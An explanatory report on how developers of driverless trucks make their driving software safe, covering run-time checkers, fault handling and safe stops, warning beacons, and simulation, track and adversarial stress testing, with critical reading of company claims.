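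The calculations also have to finish in time. According to *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), the more exact methods are still too slow for real-time verification in complex environments, and faster methods lose some accuracy. The truck brakes needlessly if the approximate set is too large, but a set that is too small may leave out the movement that causes the crash.

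### Building the limits into training

Developers can train the planner to respect the limits instead of checking its output. In reinforcement learning, they subtract points for collisions, leaving the road or, on a truck, coming close to a rollover. CaRL, the planner from the nuTruck tests, was trained without a rollover penalty.

*CorrectionPlanner* (2026), an example of the approach, uses reinforcement learning with rewards for safety and progress to train a planner that corrects its own plans. In simulation, the collision rate fell by more than 20 percent, while progress stayed close to that of the fastest competing planner.

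A limit learned in training can shape a manoeuvre from the start, so the truck does not need a late correction. But penalising a behaviour during training only makes it less likely. If the penalty is too small, the planner will occasionally collide in order to make progress. If it is too large, the planner may learn to stand still. Engineers also have to retest the limit after each retraining, like everything else the model has learned.

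### Planners with and without a safety layer

Three simulation studies from 2026 compared learned planners with and without an added layer. All three used cars, and none counted false interventions.

Hu and colleagues ran their framework with and without a test that rejects any path predicted to come within 5 cm of another road user. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) adds a filter to a planner that starts from a random path and refines it in steps. The filter corrects the speed at every step but does not change the steering. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) includes a simpler layer that brakes hard whenever a collision is less than two seconds away.

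| Layer | Collisions without and with it | Progress without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance test, Hu and colleagues, 36 routes | 17 and 10 | 74% and 75% of the route |
| Speed filter, Ku and Lyu, 68 scenarios | 100% and 10% of scenarios | No separate figure |
| Two-second brake monitor, *Causal Scene Narration*, 16 routes | No separate figure | 45% and 34% of the route |

The first result is the easiest to interpret, because only the clearance test differed and the cars drove almost the same distance. Collision counts alone can mislead, because a car that stalls never reaches the places where it might have crashed. In the same study, removing the part of the framework that rewards progress reduced collisions from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 of the 36 routes instead of 22. Adding the whole framework to a different planner on 11 routes reduced collisions from 20 to 5, but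 average route completion also fell from 85 to 71 percent.

Ku and Lyu's collision rate started at 100 percent because they chose the 68 scenarios in which the original planner had crashed. Their filter cut the rate to 10 percent, while the planner still crashed in 74 to 89 percent of those scenarios with other safety layers, so the filter does seem to help. The overall driving score on the full set from which the scenarios came is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1. However, the filter needs so much computing time that it produced only two plans a second, and a truck at 65 mph travels 14.5 metres between plans. Applying the correction only once, at the end, was much faster, but about 17 percent of the difficult scenarios still ended in a collision. Hu and colleagues' software is not yet fast enough for real-time use either.

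*Causal Scene Narration* reports that the brake monitor often braked unnecessarily, so the car kept stopping and restarting until it ran out of time. The car also scored worse on traffic violations. The monitor's two-second threshold is common in collision-warning systems for cars, but it would make a highway truck brake too late. At 65 mph, a truck two seconds from a stationary car is 58 metres away. With a half-second response and 4 m/s² brakes, it would still hit the car at about 50 mph. Each vehicle and ODD therefore needs its own threshold.

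### How limits fail

Hu and colleagues' clearance test can miss the planner's mistakes because it relies on the planner's own predictions of what other road users will do. If the planner wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, a dangerous path can pass the test. The radar-based speed limit partly makes up for this because it does not use the predictions. Hu and colleagues also tried testing paths against every predicted movement with a probability of at least 10 percent, instead of only the most likely one. The share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2 to 22.6 percent, so they went back to the most likely movement.

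Bansal and colleagues prove that a backup detector can lose its safety guarantee if it shares information with the main detector. Suppose a fault in early sensor processing makes the main detector miss a car. If the backup works separately, the truck still stops, under the assumptions of the proof. But suppose the backup uses the same processed data, the fault misleads it 30 percent of the time, and an uncorrected miss leads to an unsafe action half the time. The chance of an unsafe action then rises from zero to 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Bansal and colleagues allow the backup to use lane lines because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's output. But a fault earlier in the processing could disrupt both, and the guarantee does not cover both failing together.

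Rules can also contradict each other. "Stop at red lights" conflicts with a police officer waving the truck through. "Stay on the roadway" would prevent the truck from pulling over if the software didn't count the shoulder as roadway. With the stalled car, a door may open when the truck is too close to stop, and the truck may be able to keep a metre's clearance only by entering an occupied lane. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority. To find such conflicts, they can search simulations for situations where every proposed path breaks a rule.

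A sudden correction may create a new hazard. In one of Ku and Lyu's scenarios, a competing safety layer avoided a collision at a junction by swerving into the oncoming lane. They prevent this by changing only the speed, but their proof that a safe speed always exists relies on zero speed being an option. A loaded truck at 65 mph needs more than 100 metres to brake to a stop, and braking hard in a bend could make it jackknife.

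*Causal Scene Narration* reports that a second kind of monitor never took control in 96 logged runs, yet an improved planner's average driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7 out of 100 with the monitor running. The paper attributes the drop to the monitor's software, which also capped steering at 80 percent of its range at all times and so cut evasive manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but the researchers did not repeat the test without the cap, and the two scores' margins of error overlap slightly. A truck needs a steering limit at highway speed, but the limit should vary with speed and load, and engineers should test whether it interrupts manoeuvres that the planner has begun safely.

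Finally, caution can obstruct traffic. If a car merges into the middle of the truck's 69-metre gap, 32 metres remain. The truck can restore the gap in about 17 seconds by driving 5 mph slower than the car, but in busy traffic another car may have merged by then. Braking firmly each time would restore the gap sooner but could surprise the drivers behind.

Very small error rates also add up. A checker that tests ten paths a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one path in 100,000, the truck brakes unnecessarily about every 180 miles, or more than once on a trip between Dallas and Houston. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so some trips would have none and others several. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring the danger to persist over several checks before the truck brakes, but every extra check delays the response to a real obstacle.

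### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Aurora makes the clearest case for explicit rules. The law already states some of what a truck must do, and engineers can write a rule for wrong-way traffic without finding enough recordings of it. Urmson predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will keep adding code to correct the output until nobody can maintain that code. Bagnell says Aurora built and tested fully end-to-end systems before settling on its present design. Aurora's *The Future of AI in Self-Driving* adds the commercial argument that trucks must handle many routes and trailer types, and that engineers can train and check a system with visible intermediate results for each new condition. The weak point is the lack of figures. Bagnell gives no results from the end-to-end tests, so they cannot support Urmson's claim that Aurora's approach is the "only safe and viable" one.

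According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its robotaxi driving model as a whole, and a separate layer on the vehicle verifies each path. The parts of the model exchange learned numerical representations, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features. This design could combine the strengths of learned driving with a check that engineers can understand. Waabi makes a similar case for trucks, describing its design as both end-to-end and verifiable.

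Waymo has far more driving experience behind its design than any truck developer. It reports well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth of the serious-injury crashes it would expect from human drivers. These are the company's own figures for cars, and they reflect the whole service, including its choice of roads, so they cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. The same component generates the paths and supplies signals for validating them, so if it wrongly predicts where a cyclist is going, both the path and the check may be wrong. Waymo does not say what independent information the layer uses or how often it rejects a path.

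One argument for learning with fewer rules is the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that systems trained on data outperform hand-engineered ones as computing power grows. Urmson concedes this, and Bagnell concedes that built-in structure would be unnecessary with unlimited data and computing power. Every rule contains an engineer's guess about situations nobody has seen yet, and the guess behind the steering cap may have made driving worse. A model with enough experience might also handle the police officer at the red light better than any list of priorities would. That experience is hard to obtain for trucks, because dangerous events are rare and results from cars carry over poorly.

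The positions are more similar than their labels suggest. Aurora says it relies primarily on data to shape its trucks' driving, and Waymo puts a checking layer on top of a learned model. In practice, the positions differ on how many limits to write by hand and whether to put them inside the planner or after it.

A developer could help settle this by running one learned planner through the same truck scenarios with its invariants on and off, and with a separate checker on and off, then repeating the tests after training on more data. If Aurora is right, removing the invariants should cause extra collisions mainly in rare situations, and more training data should not eliminate the difference soon. If the advocates of fewer rules are right, the difference should shrink with each larger dataset, and a growing share of the remaining interventions should prove unnecessary. To test Waymo's approach,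 engineers could corrupt the component that produces the paths and count how often the validation layer still rejects the dangerous ones.

It would also help if developers logged every intervention on the road and had reviewers judge whether it was needed. Suppose a checker intervenes 50 times in 100,000 miles and reviewers find 45 of them unnecessary. The checker may still be worth having if the other five prevented serious collisions, but the developer should also report whether any of the 45 endangered the traffic behind. Urmson, Bagnell and Waymo give no such figures in their accounts. A freight customer could ask for them, along with a list of the sensors, maps and models the checker shares with the planner.

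## Stopping safely when something fails

A run-time checker can reject a dangerous path, but it cannot help if the brakes stop responding or mud covers the sensors. A driverless truck has to detect such problems and find somewhere to stop by itself, as a driver would in an ordinary truck.

### From a failed health check to a stop

Aurora calls its software for this the Fault Management System. It works in five steps.

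1. Diagnostic checks run constantly on the whole truck. A failed check means that the system has detected a fault.
2. The system works out how serious the fault is and which other parts still work.
3. It selects a response that engineers set in advance. The truck may continue, slow down, leave the highway or stop as soon as it safely can.
4. If the truck has to stop, the planner usually plots a path to a suitable place. This is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.
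5. The truck stops in a minimal risk condition, normally out of traffic.

Signs of a cyberattack can trigger the same responses. If a check fails before the trip, the system can prevent autonomous driving from starting.

The next table follows two faults through these steps. The outline is Aurora's, but some details are illustrative.

| Step | A trailer tyre bursts | Mud covers a camera |
|---|---|---|
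| Detect the fault | Tyre pressure drops suddenly | The image loses range and contrast |
| Judge what still works | Steering works, but braking may be weaker | Lidar and radar still cover the road ahead |
| Respond | Slow down gently and look for a safe place to pull over | Clean the lens with compressed air and washer fluid |
| Finish | Stop out of traffic and wait for repair | Continue if the lens is clean, otherwise pull over |

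The system has to respond to a fault before it can cause harm. ISO 26262 calls this time limit the fault-tolerant time interval. A truck 8.5 feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has about 53 cm between each side and the edge of the lane. If its steering fails and it drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, it leaves the lane in about half a second, so it has to detect the fault and switch to backup steering before then. If a camera gets dirty, the truck may have several minutes to respond, as long as other sensors cover the same area.

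### Choosing where to stop

Both Aurora and Torc try to avoid stopping their trucks on the highway shoulder. Aurora designates "preferred pullover" locations on frontage roads just off the highway, and a truck with a fault drives to one if it can. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its trip. If the fault clears after the truck has stopped, a remote specialist must approve the restart.

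According to Torc, the truck must above all keep operating safely and avoid creating a hazard for others. If it cannot reach its destination, it should drive on with reduced capability to a safe place such as a truck stop or exit ramp. It pulls over at the roadside only in safety-critical situations.

In practice, these policies are similar. Aurora's engineers can inspect each preferred location in advance for space and lighting, but a location is useful only if the truck can reach it. Exit ramps are easier to find, but drivers leaving the highway may not expect a stopped truck there. Neither company's description gives the distance a truck may drive with a given fault, although that limit largely determines how often trucks stop on the shoulder.

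Stopping on the shoulder is dangerous because it leaves the truck right beside fast traffic. Interstate shoulders are commonly 10 feet wide, so even a truck at the outer edge is only about 18 inches from the traffic lane. A car that drifts slightly can hit the truck, and a mechanic may have to work in that gap.

A stopped truck may also wait a long time for help. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions About What Happens*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical truck with a failed tyre that waits 45 minutes on a dark interstate for a support vehicle. If the truck could still drive at 45 mph, it would reach a preferred location 6 miles ahead in 8 minutes. Driving on is probably less risky than waiting if the fault is a dirty camera, but it may not be if a tyre has burst, because the tyre can throw off tread, damage brake lines or catch fire.

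### Redundancy and common causes

A truck can reach a safe place only if it can still steer and brake. Aurora duplicates its steering, braking, power, computing and communication systems so that if one fails, its duplicate can take over. For example, a second computer with its own power supply can store a recent stopping path and follow it if the main computer fails.

As an invented example, suppose a truck has two brake controllers, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and needs 10 minutes to reach a stopping place after the main one fails. The chance that the second controller also fails in those 10 minutes depends heavily on what else the engineers assume.

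| Assumption | Truck loses both controllers about once in |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent, and the backup works when the main controller fails | 600 million hours |
| Backup failures stay hidden until a daily test | 8 million hours |
| Backup failures stay hidden until a test every 1,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
| The backup works, but 1% of main failures also disable it | 1 million hours |

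If 200 trucks each drive 20 hours a day, the fleet drives about 1.5 million hours a year. Under the last assumption, some truck in the fleet would lose both controllers about once every eight months.

Regular tests can reveal hidden failures, but FreightWaves points out that they require specialised technicians and tools, in hubs that do not yet exist along most of the routes developers eventually want to serve.

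Common-cause failures, in which one event disables both a system and its backup, are harder to deal with. Two computers may overheat together if they share a cooling system, or crash on the same input if they run the same software. Tread from a burst tyre can cut two cables that run side by side. Aurora says the risk of such a failure is very small, but gives no figure. A customer could ask for a list of everything the two systems share, including wiring, power, cooling and software.

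### What remote staff can decide

Staff in Aurora's Command Center can see a truck's sensor feeds and suggest what it should do, for example at an unusual road closure. They can also speak to the police. They cannot drive the truck, and it follows a suggestion only when its own software determines that doing so is safe.

The truck can therefore steer and brake without a connection, but it needs one to get advice, report a problem and receive approval to restart. Aurora's account of the Command Center gives no rule for a truck that loses its connection completely. A reasonable rule would let the truck continue for a few minutes, because mobile coverage has gaps, and then send it to a preferred location to wait until the connection returns.

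Remote staff can also be overloaded when many vehicles need help at once. FreightWaves reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disrupted more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis, and that the city's 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Before expanding its fleet, a truck developer should therefore test how many simultaneous stops its staff can handle.

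### When pulling over causes harm

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a fallback manoeuvre injured a pedestrian. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, a hit-and-run driver struck her and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, then GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath. Because the car was programmed to pull over after a collision, it set off again, reached 7 mph and dragged her 20 feet.

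Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the software had lost track of a woman after the impact. The car could have behaved the same way with every part working, because it followed a rule that made no allowance for a person underneath. Getting out of traffic usually reduces risk, but after a collision the software first needs evidence that the car can move without hurting anyone.

Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Anyone investigating a fallback failure therefore needs the vehicle's recorded data as well as the developer's account.

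Aurora designs its trucks to alert a remote specialist after a collision and to immobilise themselves once they have come to a complete stop. Flashing amber lights above the mirrors show first responders that they can approach. A rule like this would have prevented the Cruise car's second movement in San Francisco, because the car had already stopped and moved again only to follow its rule about pulling over after a collision.

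A heavy truck may fail to detect a collision with a pedestrian. If an 80,000 lb truck hits someone at 65 mph, the impact slows it by little more than 0.1 mph, so engineers cannot rely on a deceleration sensor alone. The truck should stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath, even though a stopped truck may block a highway lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

### Beacons in place of warning triangles

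When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. FMCSA's exemption, which runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031, lets Level 4 trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. Garner-Bunch, in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), and Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir* (2026) give the main conditions:

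- The beacons must be visible from the front and rear and have a redundant power source.
- They must come on as soon as possible, within five minutes at most, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on too.
- The truck must stay within its validated ODD and may not carry passengers or hazardous materials.
- Operators other than Aurora must notify FMCSA in advance and certify that they meet the conditions.
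- Operators must report any crash that happens while the beacons are on, or should be, within five days. They must also submit annual reports.

FMCSA has said it will revoke Aurora's exemption if safety falls below the previous level, according to Shepardson's *Les États-Unis accordent à Aurora une dérogation concernant un dispositif de sécurité*.

The agency had rejected a broader request from Aurora and Waymo in 2024. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the two studies the companies submitted. In the first, which Waymo sponsored, Virginia Tech researchers had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track, half of them at night. Participants preferred beacons to triangles. In the second, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and measured the reactions of more than 7,000 passing vehicles. Similar proportions of drivers responded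 to beacons and triangles, at similar distances. Neither study report describes the weather. FMCSA decided that the studies provided too little evidence for a nationwide exemption covering loosely defined beacons.

By 2026, FMCSA viewed the beacons more favourably. Infobae reports that the agency found drivers braked or changed lanes farther away when they saw beacons than when they saw triangles, and passed more slowly at night. This is a stronger result than that of Aurora's own study, which found similar distances for both devices. FMCSA also found no evidence that triangles substantially improve drivers' reaction times, so it was comparing the beacons with a device of uncertain value.

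Aurora's experience under a temporary waiver adds little evidence. According to its application, as summarised in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles between October 2025 and January 2026. Aurora reported no beacon faults, and no collisions while the trucks were stopped with their beacons on. However, the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total, so the true collision rate could still be as high as one every three hours at the 95 percent confidence level.

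FMCSA received 402 comments on the 2026 application. One commenter, quoted in Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026), argued that triangles matter mainly because they warn drivers before they reach the truck. On a divided highway, the farthest triangle normally goes 200 feet behind the truck, which gives a driver at 65 mph about two seconds of warning. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, a truck driver can place it up to 500 feet away, which gives about five seconds. Triangles have a clear advantage there because approaching drivers can see them before they can see the truck. Developers can reduce the problem by programming trucks to avoid stopping just beyond a bend or crest where possible.

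Warning triangles also work without electricity. In 2023, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) objected that Aurora had described no backup in case the lights failed (Land Line, *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock*, 2026). An electrical fault could stop a truck and disable its warning lights at the same time. The redundant power source makes this less likely, but it cannot help if the truck is on its side or an angled trailer hides the beacons.

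In Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency replies that triangles can fall over, and that drivers may misplace them or be too badly injured to put them out. It says it has no data showing that beacons fail more often than triangles. That is fair, but the lack of data doesn't show that beacons fail less often either. The crash reports the exemption requires should help settle the question, especially if operators also publish how long their trucks spend stopped with beacons on.

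### Fallback tests before release

Developers can deliberately cause faults in simulation or on a closed track. A truck should pass at least the following tests before it runs without a driver.

| Fault or situation | The truck passes if |
|---|---|
| A front or trailer tyre bursts at 65 mph with a full load | It stays in its lane and stops out of traffic |
| Mud covers one sensor, then several | It cleans them, or slows down and pulls over |
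| Main steering, braking, power or computing fails in a bend or on a slope | The backup takes over before the truck leaves its lane, and it stops within the planned distance |
| One event affects both a main system and its backup, such as a voltage drop | It still stops under control |
| A backup is already broken before the trip | It does not start driving autonomously |
| The connection drops while it is driving or stopped | It follows the set rule and does not restart without approval |
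| The preferred location is blocked | It finds another safe place to stop |
| A dummy lies underneath after a light impact | It stays still and alerts remote staff |
| Main power fails after it has stopped | The beacons and hazard lights stay on |

Engineers should repeat each test at different speeds, with different loads and on different surfaces. A truck that passes 30 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. Engineers should also run the truck without any faults and count how often it stops anyway, since a false alarm can leave a working truck on the shoulder. A freight customer can ask for the results for the exact software version that will haul its loads, including any failed tests.

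## Testing in simulation, on the track and on the road

Developers test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads because each method has limits. For example, engineers can simulate a million encounters with an unlit car that sticks out into the truck's lane, but the simulation may misrepresent how such a car looks at night. They can test with a real parked car on a track, but only for a few dozen runs. On public roads, a truck may go months without encountering one.

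### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show about the unlit car | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded drive | Whether new perception software finds the car in real sensor data | What would happen if the truck drove differently |
| Altered recording | Whether the truck still copes if the car sticks out 20 cm further | Mistakes in the altered data |
| Synthetic scenario | How the truck responds to thousands of versions that nobody has recorded | Anything the designers left out |
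| Bench test on the truck's own computer | Whether the software responds in time | The behaviour of tyres, brakes and trailer |
| Closed track | Real braking distance and clearance with a full load | Ordinary traffic and most rare combinations |
| Supervised public driving | How other drivers react, and events that nobody predicted | Most dangerous events, because they are rare |

How Aurora creates a simulated test depends on how often the event occurs. It turns both common and rare events from its own drives directly into simulations, then varies the rare ones to get more cases. Aurora describes one recorded drive in which a speeding car cut in with less than 3.5 feet of clearance. In simulation, engineers could reduce the clearance to 2 feet or add a vehicle in the next lane. For events its trucks have never encountered, Aurora builds scenes from NHTSA's list of situations that lead to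 crashes.

Most of Aurora's perception tests still use real recordings. For example, specialists label a piece of debris in a recording, and engineers check whether each new software version finds it. Synthetic scenarios can instead supply artificial sensor data, or skip perception and give the planner a list of objects. Skipping perception takes much less computation, but the test then can't show that an unlit car is harder to detect than a lit one. When a developer reports millions of simulated tests, an outsider should ask how many of them included perception.

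### When a replay stops being valid

In a replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Suppose the truck originally held 65 mph with a car 30 metres behind it, and a new planner slows to 60 mph. A real driver would slow down too, but the recorded car keeps its speed and hits the trailer about 13 seconds later, so the test reports a collision that would probably never have happened.

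A replay can also hide a real problem. For example, a driver in the left lane may have seen the truck's indicator and dropped back to let it in. If the new planner signals two seconds later, the recorded car still drops back at the original moment, before the truck has signalled. The lane change looks safe, although a real driver might not have left a gap.

The sensor data has the same weakness. If the new planner moves the truck a metre to the left, the recorded images still show the road from the old position. A replay therefore works well for testing perception by itself, but it can test a planner only until the truck's path differs noticeably from the recorded one.

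Engineers replace the recorded road users with software models that react to the truck, and generate new sensor data from the truck's new position. The test results then depend on those models. If the simulated drivers yield too readily, merging will look easier than it is. It makes sense to repeat each test with simulated drivers who range from cooperative to aggressive, and to check that range against real traffic.

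### Searching for a collision

Most random variations of a scenario end safely, so running them uses a lot of computing time and finds few failures. In an adversarial search, software instead looks for conditions that make the truck crash. Such a search might start from the scenario with the unlit car.

1. Engineers choose a starting scene, such as a truck at 65 mph approaching a stalled car.
2. They choose a signal to disturb, such as the speed that perception reports for the car. They also set how large the errors can be and how likely each size is.
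3. The search software picks a series of errors, one for each moment of the run, and the simulated truck drives with them.
4. It scores the run. A collision scores highest, and a near miss scores higher than a wide one.
5. It uses the scores to choose the next series of errors, and repeats the process many times.
6. Engineers examine the collisions, discard any that could not happen, and estimate how often the others would occur on the road.

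The timing of an error can matter as much as its size. If the perception software estimates that the stalled car is moving almost as fast as the truck, the planner will not brake. The truck covers 87 metres during a three-second error of this kind. If the error starts 300 metres from the car, 213 metres remain, and a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second response time can stop in 120. If it starts at 200 metres, 113 metres remain and the truck hits the car at about 17 mph, a collision that testing the error only at 300 metres would miss.

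### BreakPoint and adaptive stress testing

According to Smith, Kodiak's search tool, BreakPoint, adds realistic, time-varying errors to the signals in the driving software and steers the search towards a collision. An analysis takes minutes, and any of the company's driving-software developers can run one. The results feed into Kodiak's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), its estimate of collision rates.

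Smith gives one example of a discovery, the speed error for stalled vehicles on Kodiak's industrial routes. Kodiak estimates that a truck would meet this type of scenario once in tens of thousands of miles, but Smith does not show how the company arrived at that figure. If the estimate is right, a large fleet would still meet the scenario often. At one occurrence in 50,000 miles, 200 trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would meet it twice a day on average. Kodiak says the discovery allowed it to address the problem, but Smith does not describe the fix or say how often the speed error would have caused a collision.

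If the search tool adds an error and the truck crashes, the test shows that the truck cannot tolerate that error, but not that the real perception software ever makes it. Engineers can check whether it does by running the software on recordings of stalled vehicles and comparing its speed estimates with the true speed of zero.

Adaptive stress testing, a published method of the same kind, looks for the most likely series of errors that ends in a failure. Moss, Gupta and colleagues extended it at Stanford University in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021), which was sponsored by the insurer Allstate. The search software learns by reinforcement, as some planners do, but it is rewarded for making the vehicle crash. It treats the driving software as a black box, so it needs only the inputs and the resulting behaviour.

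The reward also depends on how probable the errors are. Without that part, the search could simply make the truck blind, which would cause a crash but reveal little. If the errors at each step are independent, the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the software can collect its reward one step at a time:

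> ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

In an invented example, the truck hits the stalled car after either one huge speed error, with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, or five moderate errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the moderate errors are treated as independent, their combined probability is 1 in 100,000, so the search ranks them as more likely than the huge error. But if the car's odd angle causes all five, they will usually occur together, and the true probability may be close to 1 in 10. Assuming independence would then underestimate the danger by a factor of up to 10,000.

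Moss and colleagues made the search more practical in two main ways. Camera images and lidar data contain too many values to search directly, so the team added errors to the perception system's output instead and learned their probabilities from simulation runs. They also added the closing speed between the vehicles to the reward, which guides the search before it has found any collision.

The two tools have a lot in common, and Smith says that Kodiak's innovation is connecting the search to the risk assessment, not any single technique. Moss and colleagues published their method and code, but tested fairly simple driver models in a two-dimensional simulator. Kodiak applies BreakPoint to its own trucks' software but has published neither the search method nor the number of failures it found. A fair test of BreakPoint would be to plant known faults in a copy of the software and compare how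 many it finds with how many a random search finds in the same computing time.

Neither tool's raw results give a real-world collision rate. If a search produces 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the truck would crash in 5 percent of real encounters, because the search software selects bad conditions. A search that finds no collisions may have missed the conditions that cause them.

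### Checking the simulator against the road

These results all depend on how closely the simulator matches reality. The most direct check is to drive a real truck, recreate the same scene in simulation and compare what the driving software does in each. Waabi's founder, Urtasun, calls this pair-setting in *Simulator realism* (2025). Waabi first builds a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the recorded scene with its vehicles, weather and road surface. The simulation runs from that starting point for tens of seconds, with the driving software steering the simulated truck and other road users reacting to it. Engineers then compare the simulated truck's path with the real one.

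Urtasun argues convincingly that this is better than comparing overall statistics, because a simulated truck and a real one may brake hard equally often but for different reasons. In her example, the simulated truck brakes for pedestrians who are not there, while the real one brakes because it mistakes shreds of tyre for something else.

Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7 percent, which it calculates as follows:

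> Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun does not say what the distance between the two paths is relative to, and the meaning of the score depends on this. Waabi may divide it by the length of the drive, which is about 580 metres for a truck travelling at 65 mph for 20 seconds. If the real truck changed lanes halfway through and the simulated truck never did, they would be one lane's width (3.7 metres) apart for half the time, or about 1.8 metres on average. That is 0.3 percent of 580 metres, so a simulation that missed the lane change would still score 99.7 percent. Waabi may use a stricter calculation, but a reader cannot tell from the formula.

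The published examples are also routine manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Changing lanes to give room to a vehicle on the shoulder, then merging back | 99.8% |
| Changing lanes to take an exit | 99.3% |
| Letting other vehicles merge | 99.7% |
| Changing lanes because of a slow truck, then returning | 99.0% |
| Changing lanes for merging traffic | 99.3% |

Waabi describes the 99.7 percent as an average. Urtasun calls the paired tests extensive but does not say how many there were, how many took place at night or in rain, or what the worst score was. A few serious failures barely change an average, just as they barely change an overall pass rate. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 paired drives the real truck braked for no reason and the simulated truck did not. Even if each of those pairs scored only 90 percent, the average would fall by just 0.1 points.

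Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that matching paths across enough realistic situations would basically prove "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". But Waabi can only compare simulated paths with those a real truck has driven, and developers need simulation most for crashes that nobody can safely stage. Good matches on lane changes provide some support for simulated crashes, since the simulator uses much of the same sensor and vehicle modelling for both. But they provide little evidence that it accurately simulates a skid on a wet bend or an unlit car at an odd angle.

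Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's claim that its simulator can prove the trucks safe without accumulating miles on real roads. The evidence published with the score does not support such a strong claim. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) gives a more cautious account, in which road tests are mainly for final validation, and bench and real-world tests cover hardware that the simulator cannot.

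An outsider could ask Waabi for the sideways and lengthwise errors in metres, listed by scenario type. A 1.8-metre error along the road is usually harmless, but the same error sideways would put a truck out of its lane, because a truck in the middle of its lane has only about half a metre to spare on each side. An outsider could also ask how much two real drives through the same staged scene differ, and how often the simulator reproduces the real truck's mistakes.

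### Aurora's reconstructed crashes

*Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes how Aurora tested its software on simulated recreations of real fatal collisions. The collisions involved human-driven heavy trucks on the company's Dallas-Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle whose actions started the crash. Aurora says its system would have prevented all 29.

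The result is plausible and is useful evidence about some human failings. Software does not fall asleep or look at a phone, and long-range sensors can help in the dark. The team also reports consistently strong results across varied speeds and positions, so the claim does not depend on one exact version of each crash.

However, the study includes only situations in which a human driver failed. It omits the far more common situations that people handled safely, and a driverless truck might crash in some of those. If the software prevented all 29 crashes but caused 40 new ones on the same route, the result would still be 29 out of 29. The study therefore cannot show whether replacing human drivers would reduce total deaths.

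Software can also fail in ways that people rarely do. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said a faulty model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected correct lidar data. A collection of crashes by human drivers is unlikely to include that failure. The same is true of the scenarios Aurora builds from NHTSA's crash types, which come from police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles.

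Choosing initiating vehicles also narrows the study by leaving out crashes in which someone else made the first mistake and the truck had to respond, for example when a car crossed into its path. Those crashes are often harder to prevent, because the truck cannot avoid them just by driving correctly. Beuse does not give the total number of crashes examined or say how many of the initiating vehicles were trucks.

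The reconstructions also depend on incomplete records. A police report may give the vehicles' positions and the weather, but it rarely contains every vehicle's exact speed or what a lidar would have detected. For a later study, *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), Aurora says it created scenarios for 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California "using and varying details from police reports". The study is broader in one respect, because Aurora also put its system in the position of vehicles that had to react. Its headline claim is weaker, however, because Aurora says its system would not have caused any of the collisions, which does not mean it would have prevented all of them.

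Even if the simulated crashes were a random sample, 29 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. The simulations were also run well before Aurora's first driverless trip in 2025, so they do not cover later software. A stronger study would have an independent team choose the crashes, include every truck in a responding role, and run the software version that Aurora is about to release. It would also need a large sample of ordinary drives to look for new crashes.

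### Bench and track tests

Engineers connect the truck's own computer to simulated sensors and controls on a test bench to check that the software runs fast enough for a moving truck, because a simulation in a data centre can pause while the software finishes its calculations. If the software takes 0.2 seconds longer on the bench than in the data centre, a truck at 65 mph would travel another 5.8 metres before braking. Engineers can also safely cut the power or disconnect a sensor on the bench.

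On a closed track, engineers can measure how a loaded truck brakes and correct the simulator if it is wrong. They can also stage encounters that are rare on highways. Aurora uses tracks to collect data on people lying in the road at different angles to the lane, because its trucks rarely if ever meet them in traffic. Kodiak's *Safety, first and always* describes tests with dummies in place of pedestrians.

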